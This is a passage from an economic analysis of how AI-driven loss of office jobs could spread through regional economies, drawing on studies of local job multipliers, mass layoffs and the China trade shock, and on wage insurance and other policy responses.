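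The multiplier matters most for tradable jobs, which serve customers outside the area. If AI replaces a dentist's receptionist, the dentist either keeps the receptionist's wages as profit or charges patients less, and most of the money probably stays in the area. Many exposed jobs similarly serve local customers. Digital Planet's projected income losses for each metro count only the displaced workers' own pay, so any harm to local businesses would add to those losses.

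### Estimates of the multiplier

The best-known estimates come from a 2010 paper by Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley. *Local Multipliers and Human Capital in the US and Sweden* (Moretti and Thulin, 2012) restates its results and repeats the analysis for Sweden. Moretti used American census data from 1980, 1990 and 2000 to compare the growth of manufacturing jobs in each metropolitan area with the growth of other jobs. A city that reduces crime might attract both factories and restaurants, so a simple comparison would mislead. He therefore used a shift-share prediction, which estimates each city's manufacturing growth from national trends.

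A predicted 10% rise in manufacturing jobs was associated with a rise of about 3.3% in other local jobs. There were about 4.8 other jobs for each manufacturing job, so each extra manufacturing job brought about 1.6 others (0.33 × 4.8). Each extra job for a worker with at least some college education brought an estimated 2.5 others, and each extra high-tech job brought an estimated 4.9, presumably because these workers earn more and so spend more locally.

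The 2.5 estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is 1.54, so the data are compatible with anything from slightly below zero to about 5.5. Applying Moretti's figures to knowledge work is a more basic problem, because he counted manufacturing as tradable and services, including banking and law, as local. His multipliers therefore describe the effect of factory jobs on a city, and the "local" jobs in them include some held by bankers and lawyers.

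Van Dijk (2015), in *Local Multipliers In United States Cities*, obtained some of Moretti's files and reproduced the multiplier of 1.6. He then counted geographically concentrated services, such as New York's finance industry, as tradable, left each city out of the national trends used to predict its own growth, and corrected the weights. Together these changes cut the multiplier to 0.84 and made the result for skilled workers statistically insignificant. But van Dijk (2017), in *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities*, again estimates a multiplier of 1.6 or 1.7, with 2.0 to 2.3 for high-wage workers, so one researcher's choices of method can evidently halve or double the estimate.

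Bartik and Sotherland's multiplier of 1.3 to 1.8 for local labour markets includes the original job, so it means 0.3 to 0.8 extra jobs for each original one. They argue that Moretti's method can miss the harm that growth does to other exporters. In their example, a new plant with 1,000 jobs drives up local costs, and other manufacturers cut 250 jobs. If 750 service jobs follow, Moretti's method compares them with the net gain of 750 manufacturing jobs and finds one extra job for each. But the total gain is 1,500 jobs, which is only half an extra job for each of the plant's 1,000.

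Osman and Kemeny (2022), in *Local job multipliers revisited*, also find that each new job creates about half an extra local job, and that each new high-tech job creates less than one. By contrast, Goos, Konings and Vandeweyer estimate that each high-skilled worker in Europe creates up to five jobs in less-skilled local services.

| Extra local jobs for each job | Average | High-skilled, high-wage or high-tech |
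|---|---|---|
| Moretti and Thulin, United States | 1.6 | 2.5 (skilled), 4.9 (high-tech) |
| Moretti and Thulin, Sweden | 0.5 | 3 (university-educated), 1 (high-tech) |
| Van Dijk, 2015 | 0.8 | not significant |
| Van Dijk, 2017 | 1.6–1.7 | 2.0–2.3 (high-wage) |
| Bartik and Sotherland | 0.3–0.8 | 0.9–1.0 (high-tech) |
| Osman and Kemeny | 0.5 | under 1 (high-tech) |

For a typical region, a figure between 0.5 and 1 looks more plausible than 2.5. The figure may be higher in technology hubs. Bartik and Sotherland find that in places that already have an above-average share of high-tech jobs, each additional high-tech job brings almost two other jobs. If the same holds in reverse, losing 1,000 software jobs would hurt San Jose more than Toledo.

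### A region that loses 30,000 jobs

Suppose a region with a million jobs loses 30,000 tradable knowledge jobs to AI.

| Multiplier | Further local jobs lost | Total lost | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15,000 | 45,000 | 4.5% |
| 1.6 | 48,000 | 78,000 | 7.8% |
| 2.5 | 75,000 | 105,000 | 10.5% |

With a multiplier of 0.5, two-thirds of the lost jobs are knowledge jobs, but with 2.5, more than 70% are in places like shops, restaurants and clinics. In that case, most of the people affected would have looked safe on a map of AI exposure. Moretti measured changes over ten years, so even if a multiplier of 1.6 is right, the 48,000 further jobs would not all be lost in the first year.

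### Why losses may differ from gains

Economists usually present multipliers as the benefit of attracting jobs, but the data behind them include losses. Manufacturing employment in the cities Moretti studied fell overall between 1980 and 2000. But he fitted a single line through the cities that gained jobs and those that lost them, which assumes that losing 1,000 jobs eliminates as many other local jobs as gaining 1,000 creates.

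The harm could be smaller at first, because people who lose their jobs can keep spending from savings and unemployment benefits. Houses also remain when employers leave, and the resulting cheap housing may keep people in a shrinking city, where they still need shops and dentists. But employers are often reluctant to cut pay, so the city may take a long time to become cheap enough to attract new firms.

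Studies of mass layoffs measure losses directly. In *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2017) compared German districts where a large employer in a tradable industry cut at least 500 jobs with similar districts where none did. The average layoff removed about 1,700 jobs, or 1.9% of the district's employment. Four years later, the district had lost more than 3,000 jobs. Districts lost about 0.4 local service jobs for each tradable job lost, close to the lower American estimates, and regional wages did not fall.

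However, other tradable firms lost more than local services did, especially those in the same broad industry as the firm that made the layoffs. If knowledge regions follow this pattern, a bank's cuts could threaten neighbouring financial firms more than local coffee shops.

In Britain, Laws (2020), in *Localised Employment Spillovers*, finds that layoffs do the most damage to firms that sell locally. The effect roughly halves with every kilometre and lasts at least five years. A café three kilometres from a bank that cut jobs would therefore suffer about an eighth as much as one next door. *How do mass lay-offs affect regional economies*, which covers European layoffs between 2008 and 2018, finds lasting job losses that were worse on average in rural regions.

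Recent cuts to the American federal workforce resemble AI displacement more closely, since many federal employees do office work. In *Do Federal Layoffs Have Ripple Effects on Local Economies*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2025) compared changes in federal employment up to May 2025 with adverts on a job site for low-skill work. A 1% fall in federal jobs was associated with only a 0.03% fall in adverts. In Baltimore, which had about 12,000 federal workers, losing a tenth of them would mean six or seven fewer adverts a month out of 1,500.

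That effect is about a tenth of what Moretti's multipliers imply. The long-run effect is probably larger, because few federal workers had left by May 2025 and those who had could still find other work fairly easily. Borovičková and Macaluso expected larger effects as the labour market weakened.

### Who receives the saved wages

When a factory closes, the town loses both its wages and its profits. A bank that replaces analysts with AI still has its clients, and the money it used to pay the analysts goes to other people. The harm to the region depends partly on where those people live.

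Suppose the 30,000 displaced workers earned $120,000 each, or $3.6 billion a year. Their employers spend a tenth of this on AI from companies elsewhere, which leaves $3.24 billion. If all of that goes to distant shareholders, or to distant clients through lower prices, the region loses the full $3.6 billion. If half goes to local partners and remaining staff, the region loses $1.98 billion, or 55% of the full amount. Assuming that local job losses are proportional to lost income, the region would then lose about 26,000 local jobs instead of 48,000 with a multiplier of 1.6.

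A law firm whose partners live nearby would therefore do less damage to the local economy by automating than an international bank with shareholders worldwide. The partners' extra spending would not fully make up for the lost wages, because rich people save much of any increase in income. They also spend a larger share of their income on personal services, as Moretti and Thulin point out, so some of the jobs that survive might be for nannies and personal trainers rather than sandwich shop workers.

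### New York's tax revenue

New York City collects its own income tax, so losing well-paid jobs would directly reduce the money it has for schools and policing. London depends much more on national taxes. *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026), a report by the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, sets out five scenarios, four of them adapted from the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics. In the baseline scenario, AI raises productivity gradually and does little harm to employment. The table compares the other four scenarios with this baseline.

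| Scenario | Probability | Private-sector jobs, end of 2030 | Total tax revenue to mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI investment boom collapses | 25% | about the same | −$9 billion |
| AI replaces jobs quickly | 20% | −96,000 | −$5.5 billion |
| Productivity and wages both boom | 15% | +28,000 | +$8 billion |
| Severe white-collar job losses | 5% | −247,000 | −$14 billion |

New York would lose more revenue if AI disappointed investors than if it quickly replaced workers. A collapse in share prices would cut Wall Street's 2026 profits to $33 billion, compared with $52 billion in the baseline. If AI replaced jobs quickly, those profits would rise to $56 billion, and business tax revenue would hold steady while income tax revenue fell.

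The probability-weighted average loss across the scenarios is about $2.9 billion against the baseline, or just over 1% of the revenue from these taxes. The probabilities are only judgements, but on these numbers the main danger to New York's budget is the unlikely severe scenario, which would cost about 6% of that revenue.

These forecasts don't establish the size of the multiplier. In the severe scenario, New York ends 2030 with 145,000 fewer jobs in office industries and about 102,000 fewer in all others, or 0.7 for each office job. In the scenario where AI replaces jobs quickly, the ratio is more than two to one. Both scenarios also include a national slowdown, which would reduce local employment even if no office workers in New York lost their jobs.

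New York City would have limited ability to make up a large shortfall. In the severe scenario, revenue is $5 billion below the baseline in fiscal year 2029 alone. City Hall recently proposed, then dropped, a 9.5% property tax increase that would have raised $3.7 billion. The increase would have used up nearly all of the city's remaining legal authority to raise the tax, according to the New York City Comptroller. The city's two main reserves hold $7.2 billion, about half of the total loss in the severe scenario.

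### Offices, housing and transit

The comptroller's scenarios leave out property tax because it responds slowly to the economy, but a 2023 projection by his predecessor gives some idea of the risk. If office values fell by 40% between 2023 and 2029, New York would lose $1.1 billion in the 2027 fiscal year, or 3% of its property tax revenue, according to The Real Deal's *NYC office struggles no threat to tax revenue* (2023). The city could manage that loss because it has so much other property to tax, but a suburb that depends on one large office park would be in more trouble.

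Manhattan's offices show no sign of such a slump. Firms leased nearly 31 million square feet there in 2025, a third more than in 2024, and leasing accelerated in early 2026. CRE Daily's *New York AI Warning Raises Stakes for Office Market* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies adding to demand. Large office leases often run for ten years or more, so these deals suggest that many employers still expect to need the space in the 2030s. Long leases also mean that a bank that cuts staff may keep paying for empty desks until its lease ends, so landlords and the city could lose income years after the job cuts.

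Falling house prices would help renters but hurt owners, some of whom would then spend less. The effect on the wider economy depends on how scarce homes are. In Moretti and Thulin's model, growth raises living costs most where builders can't easily add housing, and those higher costs hold back further growth. A decline should partly reverse this. Cheaper homes in San Jose might attract nurses and teachers who can't afford to live there now, while a city with plenty of cheap housing would get less relief.

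Transit systems have high fixed costs, so they lose money quickly when people stop commuting. Suppose fares cover 60% of a railway's costs and a tenth of its passengers stop travelling. The railway has to replace revenue worth about 6% of its costs, because it still needs the same track and signals. If it raises fares or runs fewer trains, it makes commuting harder for hospital cleaners and shop assistants, and some of them may stop using it too.

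### Whether AI weakens the reasons to cluster

Rents in Manhattan and the City of London are so high that firms must gain something from being there. Gathmann and colleagues describe three advantages that economists have discussed since the nineteenth century. Firms are near their suppliers and customers, and their staff pick up ideas from people at other firms. A large pool of specialists also helps employers find the right people and helps those people find other jobs.

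A shrinking cluster can lose some of these advantages. Gathmann and colleagues estimate from the German layoffs that a 1% fall in local employment makes the remaining firms 0.22% less productive. In the region with a million jobs, losing 45,000 would lower productivity by about 1%, and losing 105,000 by about 2.4%. This may overstate the effect of AI, because many of the German employers were struggling due to mismanagement or had moved work abroad. A bank that automates its research may be thriving and still need its local lawyers.

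AI could also weaken clusters without any layoffs. Goff argues that AI companies now sell the know-how that cities used to supply. This argument applies most directly to what people learn from each other. A junior lawyer in Leeds can now ask a model questions she once needed a London colleague to answer. A small firm might also use AI instead of a specialist supplier. AI is a weaker substitute for a large local pool of workers, because an employer that still needs an experienced negotiator will want several candidates nearby.

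Richard Florida, the urbanist who coined the term "creative class", instead expects AI to make New York and San Francisco more important. In Gioino (2026), *Richard Florida says AI isn't coming for the creative class*, he divides work into manual, cognitive and social. He thinks AI is automating the first two and making social and entrepreneurial skills, which cluster in big cities, more valuable.

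Recent employment figures only partly support his view. Between August 2022 and August 2026, American performing arts and spectator sports, which gather people in one place, gained about 67,000 jobs, while film and sound recording lost 120,000, or 27%. Film-making also depends on people working closely together, and Los Angeles is one of its most famous clusters in the world, yet about 41,000 film and television workers there left the industry between 2022 and 2024. The 2023 strikes explain part of that decline, so it doesn't clearly show the effect of AI either.

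Florida's argument is mainly about how valuable face-to-face work will be, but the local multiplier also depends on how many people do it. If AI lets a banker serve twice as many clients, her meetings become more valuable, but the bank may need fewer analysts to prepare for them. Manhattan could remain the best place in the world to negotiate a merger while its restaurants sell fewer lunches to office workers. Firms that hire fewer beginners may also run short of experienced negotiators later, since people learn much of that skill by watching senior colleagues.

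### AI companies as local employers

A few cities could replace some of their lost jobs with jobs at AI companies. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) finds that the San Francisco Bay Area has 13% of all AI-related job adverts in America. It rates 195 metros on talent, innovation and adoption. San Francisco and San Jose are far ahead on all three, and another 28 metros are strong on all three. Most of the others are well behind on talent and research, although many do better on adoption.

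Two years earlier, the Bay Area had nearly a quarter of adverts for generative AI jobs, and ten metros had over 60%, according to Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster*. The Bay Area's fall to 13% doesn't prove the industry has spread out that much, because the newer figure covers all kinds of AI. Brookings sees only modest spread. Companies that build large models need scarce specialists and enormous computing power, and the first hubs to attract them have kept their lead. Florida expects New York to benefit more from applying AI than from building it.

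Even with a high multiplier, San Jose would need about one new AI job, at similar pay, to make up for each software job it lost. If each new AI job supports two others, each lost software job would have supported two as well.

The Bay Area has some protection against displacement, because if AI replaces a great deal of office work, the companies that sell it will probably be hiring and paying well. But those companies also make the area more vulnerable to a collapse in AI investment, as Wall Street does for New York. London has some of this risk too. GLA Economics' *London's Economic Outlook* (2025) warns that a fall in AI share prices would reduce hiring in the capital's technology and professional firms. State capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, are less vulnerable to a stock market crash, but they have no large AI industry whose hiring could offset the job losses if AI replaces their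 clerks.

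## How regions adjusted to earlier trade and technology shocks

If AI eliminates many of a city's analyst jobs, and then some of its barista jobs, the damage could last two years or thirty. The fifth premise in the argument for decline is that people and places will adjust too slowly to avoid lasting harm, and the usual precedent is the Rust Belt. Chakravorti told Angelo that 14 knowledge-driven metros, including San Jose and Boston, face 3.6 times the job losses of traditional manufacturing and over five times the income losses. Those predictions concern the size of the losses, and the best evidence on recovery comes from what happened to factory regions after 2000.

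### Factory regions after 2000

Barreto and colleagues' chapter in the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026* uses records that link each worker to an employer in 14 countries between 2000 and 2022. Researchers can use these records to tell whether a growing industry hired people from a shrinking one or people who had never worked in either.

Barreto and colleagues compare regions by their exposure to the growth in imports from China and from Central and Eastern Europe between 2000 and 2007. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation of extra exposure, which moves a region from the average to between the 80th and 90th percentile. The figures are percentages of the region's initial working-age population.

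| Change in jobs by 2018 | Manufacturing | Other sectors | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe (nine countries) | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Germany | −1.0 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| United States | −1.4 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| Canada | −0.4 | slightly down | down |

The manufacturing losses look small because the percentages are of all working-age adults. In the United States they amount to about one in seven manufacturing jobs, in Western Europe one in ten and in Canada one in 23. (The chapter's summary puts the American loss at 1.25 points, which would be closer to one in eight.)

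Growth in other sectors eventually made up for these losses everywhere except Canada. This happened from the start in Germany, but not until 2013 in exposed American regions and 2015 in Western European ones. Germany had an advantage because its factories made the specialised machinery that Chinese firms wanted to buy. Once exports are included, trade created more German manufacturing jobs than it destroyed. The nearest equivalent for AI is San Francisco, where companies sell the technology that threatens the city's own office jobs.

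All of these figures compare regions with each other, so an American region with a gain of 1.4 points did better than an average one. The figures leave out any effect that trade had on every region equally.

### Places recovered, but many of their workers did not

Autor and colleagues followed individual workers in the United States from 2000 to 2019. By 2019, an area with one standard deviation more exposure had 2.1 more jobs per 100 initial working-age residents than an average area. The extra jobs went mostly to people who had not been working there when the shock began.

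| Source of the change, 2000 to 2019 | Jobs per 100 initial working-age residents |
|---|---|
| People under 18 in 2000 who later started work | +1.7 |
| Adults who had no job in 2000, many of them immigrants | +1.0 |
| Fewer workers leaving for jobs elsewhere | +0.3 |
| Fewer workers arriving from elsewhere | −0.6 |
| More workers leaving employment | −0.4 |

Former factory workers who found jobs in other local sectors account for only 14% of the fall in manufacturing employment and 6% of the growth in other sectors. In Western Europe, such moves account for 12% of the manufacturing decline. Moves between regions account for a similarly small share. American workers in exposed areas became less likely to take jobs elsewhere, although economists had expected people to leave places that lost their factories.

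More than half of the fall in manufacturing jobs came from fewer young people starting work in factories. Early evidence on AI looks similar, since employers have hired fewer young people into exposed occupations while existing staff have mostly kept their jobs. After 2010, though, young people in former factory areas could find work in hospitals, schools and shops.

People who already worked in manufacturing in 2000 did worse. Their employment rate in exposed areas fell by about one percentage point by 2010 and had mostly recovered by 2019. But they were less likely to move up into well-paid jobs, even if they stayed in manufacturing. Autor and colleagues find that most of them kept working but that they did not regain all their lost earnings. They stayed in the same areas as they aged, while the communities around them changed.

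An area can gain jobs and still have a smaller share of its residents in work. Suppose a town has 100,000 working-age adults and 75,000 jobs. If it gains 2,100 jobs while its working-age population grows by 4%, the share in work falls from 75% to about 74%. This is roughly what happened in exposed American areas. The shock lowered their employment rate by 1.4 percentage points in 2010 and by about one point in 2019. The 2019 estimate was no longer clearly different from zero.

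The new jobs also paid less. About 62% of the net gain was in the lowest-paid third of jobs and only 6% in the best-paid third. Graduates accounted for more than 95% of the net gain. A recovery like this would be incomplete for a city that pays for its services by taxing high salaries, even if the number of jobs returned to normal.

Barreto and colleagues cite American research which found that government transfers replaced only a small share of lost earnings, and that exposed areas also had fewer marriages, more crime and more deaths linked to drugs and alcohol.

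This history strongly supports the fifth premise for workers who lose their jobs in mid-career. It supports the premise less strongly for places, because most of them regained the jobs they had lost, although the American recovery took more than a decade.

### Digital technology before generative AI

Barreto and colleagues also study the digital technology of the 2010s, which affected knowledge regions more directly than Chinese imports did. Their measure links patents in 40 digital technologies to industries by comparing the patents' wording with industry descriptions.

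Between 2012 and 2017, an extra standard deviation of regional exposure raised employment by 0.4% of the working-age population in Europe and the United States. The estimate for Canada is 2.0%, but the researchers advise caution about its size because of data problems. Most of the job growth was in services such as IT, finance and law, and in non-routine occupations.

Routine manual jobs declined in the regions most exposed to technology for that kind of work, except in Germany. Most people who lost these jobs left employment, while the new jobs went largely to people coming out of education. So digital technology, like trade, changed regions mainly by changing the work the next generation did.

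The patent and employment results are good evidence about what happens when technology helps office workers do their jobs, but they can't show whether knowledge regions will also gain from AI that automates those workers' tasks. The patent data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the employment results end in 2017. Software in that period helped analysts and lawyers with their work but could do little of it for them.

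The timing is also a problem, because patents filed after 2017 count towards a region's exposure but can't have caused job growth before then. If growing industries attract more patents, some of the apparent benefit of technology could be growth that was already under way. The researchers adjust for each region's earlier employment trend, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

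Studies of industrial robots, which Barreto and colleagues summarise, found more mixed effects. Employment and wages fell in American areas with more robots. Similar areas in Germany lost manufacturing jobs but gained enough service jobs to replace them. Many German workers moved to new roles within the same firm, and most of the harm fell on young people entering the labour market. If AI mainly reduces recruitment, Germany's experience with robots may be a better guide than America's experience with Chinese imports.

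### Restructuring in 449 urban labour markets

*Resilient, bouncing back or trapped?* (Ahrend, Baertsch and colleagues, 2026) covers industrial restructuring of every kind, not just restructuring caused by trade and robots, in 449 urban labour markets in Finland, France, Spain, Sweden, the UK and the United States between 1975 and 2023.

A companion paper, *Measuring industrial restructuring pressure in regions*, sets out the index used to find the hardest-hit places. The index adds up job losses in declining industries and gives more weight to losses concentrated in a few of them. A city that loses 5,000 shipbuilding jobs therefore scores higher than a similar city that loses 500 jobs in each of ten industries.

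Three-quarters of places suffered a fall in employment or productivity, according to Barreto and colleagues' summary of the results. More than half either held up well or recovered within a decade, but a large minority did not. Places did better if they had more universities and colleges, a broader range of services and a younger population, all of which London, Boston and San Jose have.

### Education, savings and mobility

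Education is the strongest reason to expect knowledge regions to do better than factory regions. Barreto and colleagues cite a study of 1,993 cities in six countries by Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli, who found that cities that started with more graduates were significantly more likely to recover from the loss of manufacturing. Boston replaced its factories with health sciences and biomedical research, and Pittsburgh replaced steel with healthcare, robotics and software. Philadelphia also has major universities, but it struggled.

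Education might help regions less with AI than it did with earlier shocks. Most graduates in those cities kept their jobs and were available to staff new industries, while factory workers bore the losses. In a knowledge-based region, many of the displaced workers would be graduates. They should still find it easier than most people to learn a new job, but some of their value to employers may have come from knowledge that AI now supplies.

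The adaptive capacity index suggests that savings are another advantage for knowledge regions, and the China shock offers some support for this. Among American manufacturing workers in exposed areas, the best-paid third had almost caught up in employment by 2019. The lowest-paid third did worse, partly because fewer of them moved up into good jobs. An earlier study of the same shock found that better-paid workers were more likely to leave manufacturing and lost less income. This evidence concerns pay rather than savings, but the two usually go together.

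Moving can help workers but hurt the regions they leave. Graduates are more likely than other Americans to move for work. In most OECD countries, however, fewer than 3% of people move between regions each year, and many factory towns kept their residents. The OECD (2026) notes that those who leave regions with low employment are often the most employable. An analyst who moves from Boston to Savannah may recover quickly, but Boston loses her spending, and a firm there that wants to expand has one fewer candidate.

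### Variety of employers

Factory towns often depended on one or two industries. In the United States, over 90% of the manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese competition were in industries such as textiles, furniture and electronics, which had employed only a third of manufacturing workers. London and New York have a much wider mix of employers, including banks, hospitals, universities, theatres and law firms.

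This variety protects a city well if a single industry collapses, but less well against AI, which affects occupations that exist in almost every industry. Suppose AI eliminates 500 clerical jobs in each of ten industries. No industry would be in crisis, and the city would score fairly low on the restructuring index. Yet 5,000 people with similar skills would be looking for work, and none of the ten industries would be hiring clerks.

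The quality of employers may matter as much as their variety. In the European regions that Barreto and colleagues studied, shrinking industries lost jobs mostly at firms that paid less than their industry's average. These firms tended to be smaller and less productive. Growing industries added jobs mainly at better-paying firms. If AI has a similar effect, a city with leading banks and law firms could keep its jobs while a town of low-cost back offices loses them.

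Small knowledge economies are less varied than London's and in that respect more like those of factory towns. Luxembourg depends on finance, and state capitals and university towns each depend on one dominant kind of employer.

### How many places are hit at once

People are more likely to move if somewhere else is hiring. Autor and colleagues suggest several reasons why factory workers did not move, including family ties, lack of money and cheaper housing at home. Another possible reason is that imports had also hurt many of the places where these workers might have looked for jobs.

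AI could cause the same problem for knowledge workers. A programmer who loses her job in Seattle might normally look for work in Austin or San Jose, but employers there have many workers with the same skills and could be cutting jobs for the same reason. She could move to a less exposed city, though it probably has fewer jobs that use her training.

One advantage of a shock that affects many places is that the central bank and the national government have a strong reason to respond. If AI exposure is as evenly spread as EIG argues, each local slump might also be shallower.

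The historical estimates only compare regions with each other, so they are a poor guide to a loss that occurs everywhere. If AI reduced employment in all regions, each might do as well as the others while its residents became worse off.

### Speed

Imports from China and Eastern Europe put pressure on factory regions for years, and American manufacturing job losses were still growing in 2019. For an area with one standard deviation more import exposure, the loss equaled about 1.1% of all local jobs by 2010 and 1.9% by 2019.

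Digital Planet predicts a loss for San Jose almost four percentage points above its national figure. Its totals have little support, but if even half of this gap appeared within five years, San Jose would fall behind by about as much as that factory area did in nineteen years.

The speed of job losses matters because regions have mostly adjusted through retirement and recruitment. About 65% of the decline in American manufacturing employment came from older workers reaching retirement age and fewer young people replacing them. In an office of 100 people whose ages are spread evenly between 25 and 65, two or three retire each year, so the firm could cut 10% of its jobs over five years without dismissing anyone. Cutting 30% in the same period would require layoffs.

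The slower path is easier on existing staff but harder on people looking for a first job, who drove the recovery after the China shock. If AI reduces entry-level hiring across office work, a region could lose the group that has helped most with recovery in the past.

Some people in the AI industry expect change to come much faster than in any earlier shock. In May 2026, Angelo reported that Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, thought half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within a year and a half. American employment data so far show no losses on that scale.

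### Where new jobs would come from

Replacing lost jobs is probably the hardest part of adjustment for knowledge regions. In European regions exposed to import competition, most new jobs were in public services, such as health and education, and in services like IT, finance and law. Office work therefore helped replace factory work, but a region losing office work to AI can't rely on it for new jobs.

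In exposed American areas, over half of the new jobs were in health and education, and many others were in shops and restaurants. Language models can do little of this work. But since 1980, growth in healthcare has not come close to offsetting the effect of lost manufacturing jobs on employment rates in American metros.

Autor and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that factory areas could pay for these services partly because their workers were ageing. As people retired, they became entitled to Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health insurance programmes for older Americans. This brought in money from outside the area, some of which paid for nurses and care workers. If they are right, a knowledge region would benefit less at first, because young people who can't find jobs as analysts don't bring in Medicare money.

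San Jose shows that a technology hub can recover from a severe shock. Its large computer hardware industry left it highly exposed to Chinese imports, but well-paid jobs outside manufacturing grew so fast there that Autor and colleagues excluded it from their analysis as an outlier. Many of those jobs were presumably in software, which is now among the work most exposed to AI. San Jose could repeat that recovery only if another well-paid industry, most obviously AI, grew as quickly.

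## Policies for exposed regions and displaced workers

AI could create two problems for regional policy. Knowledge regions such as Boston and San Jose may lose jobs that bring in much of their income. Less exposed regions such as Toledo may miss out on productivity gains because fewer of their workers and firms have a use for AI. A policy that helps with one problem can do nothing for the other or make it worse.

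### Lost jobs and missed gains

If a government paid half the cost of AI software for small firms, a Toledo parts maker might use it to prepare quotes faster and win more orders, while a Boston accounting firm might use it to do its existing work with fewer clerks. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one, could help those clerks but would not help a Toledo firm that has never tried AI.

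Training people to use AI has similar limits. The UK government and a group of technology companies aim to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. This could help firms in places where few people use AI, but it won't save jobs at a London employer that now needs four payroll clerks instead of ten.

The European Union's main regional funds are poorly suited to a decline in knowledge work. According to Barreto and colleagues, the EU allocates them mainly by a region's level of development, and 70% of the money in the two largest funds goes to less developed regions. If fund managers in Luxembourg cut staff and kept the savings as profit, the country's GDP per head would stay among the highest in Europe, and the job losses would hardly change its allocation.

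Canada's AI policy mostly aims to spread the gains from AI. The federal government supports research hubs in Montréal, Toronto–Waterloo, Edmonton and Vancouver, while regional agencies and provinces use vouchers and research partnerships to help local firms adopt AI. Brookings' advice to American states, in *How new governors and legislators can ready their states* (2026), also emphasises adoption, along with skills and infrastructure.

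### Helping places or helping people

The best reason to help exposed regions is that most people stay in them. When few workers move away, a fall in local demand for labour lowers pay and employment, often for a decade or longer. Retraining is of little use to a secretary in Springfield, Illinois, if nobody there is hiring. A local government also has a reason to consider the harm that job cuts do to the surrounding area, while the firm making the cuts does not.

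Place-based policy may only move jobs around. If San Jose pays a company to open an office for 500 people and the company closes one of the same size in Oakland, employment rises in San Jose but not in the Bay Area as a whole. Subsidies can also attract newcomers, which makes it hard to tell whether the original residents benefited. Barreto and colleagues mention both problems, and add that many local governments lack the staff to run such programmes well. Investment by the Tennessee Valley Authority and the EU suggests that infrastructure can raise productivity in the regions that receive it, but economists don't know how long the gains last.

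Support for individuals has the advantage of not requiring governments to predict which places will decline, since forecasts of AI's regional effects have already reversed once. It also directs money to people who have lost their jobs. Aid to a whole region is less targeted, because even in Digital Planet's forecast most San Jose residents would keep their jobs.

The main argument against relocation grants is that the young and educated leave first. If 2,000 analysts lose their jobs in a university town and 800 of them, mostly young, accept a grant to move, those who stay face less competition for the remaining jobs. But the town also loses 800 customers and taxpayers, which may reduce the number of those jobs.

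This objection applies mainly to help with moving. As an alternative, Austria pays unemployed people who take a job in another region up to €260 a month for travel and €400 a month for a second home. A worker can then keep the family home and continue to spend money near it. Several other countries, including Germany and Australia, also support unemployed people who take distant jobs.

### Wage insurance

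The best evidence on wage insurance comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme that helped Americans who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It ran from 1962 to 2022 and mainly offered training and longer unemployment benefits. From 2009, workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead, which paid

annual payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay)

for up to two years. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year. The total could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000.

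Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit as a natural experiment. Using data on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms that had applied to TAA, they compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with slightly younger ones. Two years after the job loss, employment was 8.8 percentage points higher in the older group.

Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which should lower employment. To measure this, the researchers looked at workers whose firms the government had turned down for TAA and found that employment was 7.7 points lower just above age 50. Subtracting this drop gives an effect of about 16.5 points for wage insurance. Almost half of that estimate comes from the drop among rejected workers, so if the drop was partly due to chance, the true effect could be closer to 9 points, which would still be large.

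Over four years, workers eligible for wage insurance earned about $18,000, or roughly 26%, more than ineligible workers, not counting the insurance payments. The gain came mostly from returning to work about three months sooner, not from finding better jobs, and the effect on employment had disappeared after four years. The government's savings on unemployment benefits and its additional tax revenue exceeded the program's cost.

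Wage insurance did not make people more likely to move away, so the payments probably supported spending in the places that had lost jobs. Hyman and colleagues suggest that governments could target wage insurance at particular places, which would combine support for workers with support for regions.

The workers in this study were only partly like those in exposed office jobs. Only 17% of the TAA-approved group had a degree, compared with 28% of displaced workers nationally. Workers in the group had typically been with the same employer for seven years, and their average pay was $45,160 in 2010 prices. Some worked in services, and the researchers found no difference in the effect by education or local unemployment. The results probably apply fairly well to an experienced bookkeeper, but less well to a Manhattan analyst.

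The analyst would also receive very little under the old payment limits. If her pay fell from $120,000 to $80,000, she would get nothing because her new job would pay too much for her to qualify. If it fell to $50,000, she would lose $140,000 over two years and receive $10,000, or 7% of her loss. The worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would recover half of his loss. To support local spending, a scheme for knowledge regions would need higher limits, although taxpayers might object to topping up an $80,000 salary.

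Wage insurance may work less well when many people in one city need it. If 1,000 analysts are competing for 50 openings, it may help some get hired sooner, but it can't create jobs for the other 950. The estimate that wage insurance under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) paid for itself doesn't account for this competition. Fewer than 0.3% of Americans claiming unemployment benefits were eligible for that scheme.

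Low take-up is another problem. Only about 30,000 people received payments from 2009 to 2021, and many eligible workers seem not to have known about the scheme. Hyman and colleagues focused on firms where they expected high take-up in order to get a clear result, but their conclusions also held for the full sample. A Canadian trial that paid 75% of lost wages had only modest effects, partly because people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. A German scheme required workers to apply before starting their new job, and few did. A new scheme would probably reach more people if it used tax records to pay them automatically.

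The United States has had no national wage insurance since Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) ended. Robert Litan, who co-wrote an early wage insurance proposal in 1986, has published a costed plan for "transition insurance" for workers displaced by AI (Litan 2026, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*).

### Retraining

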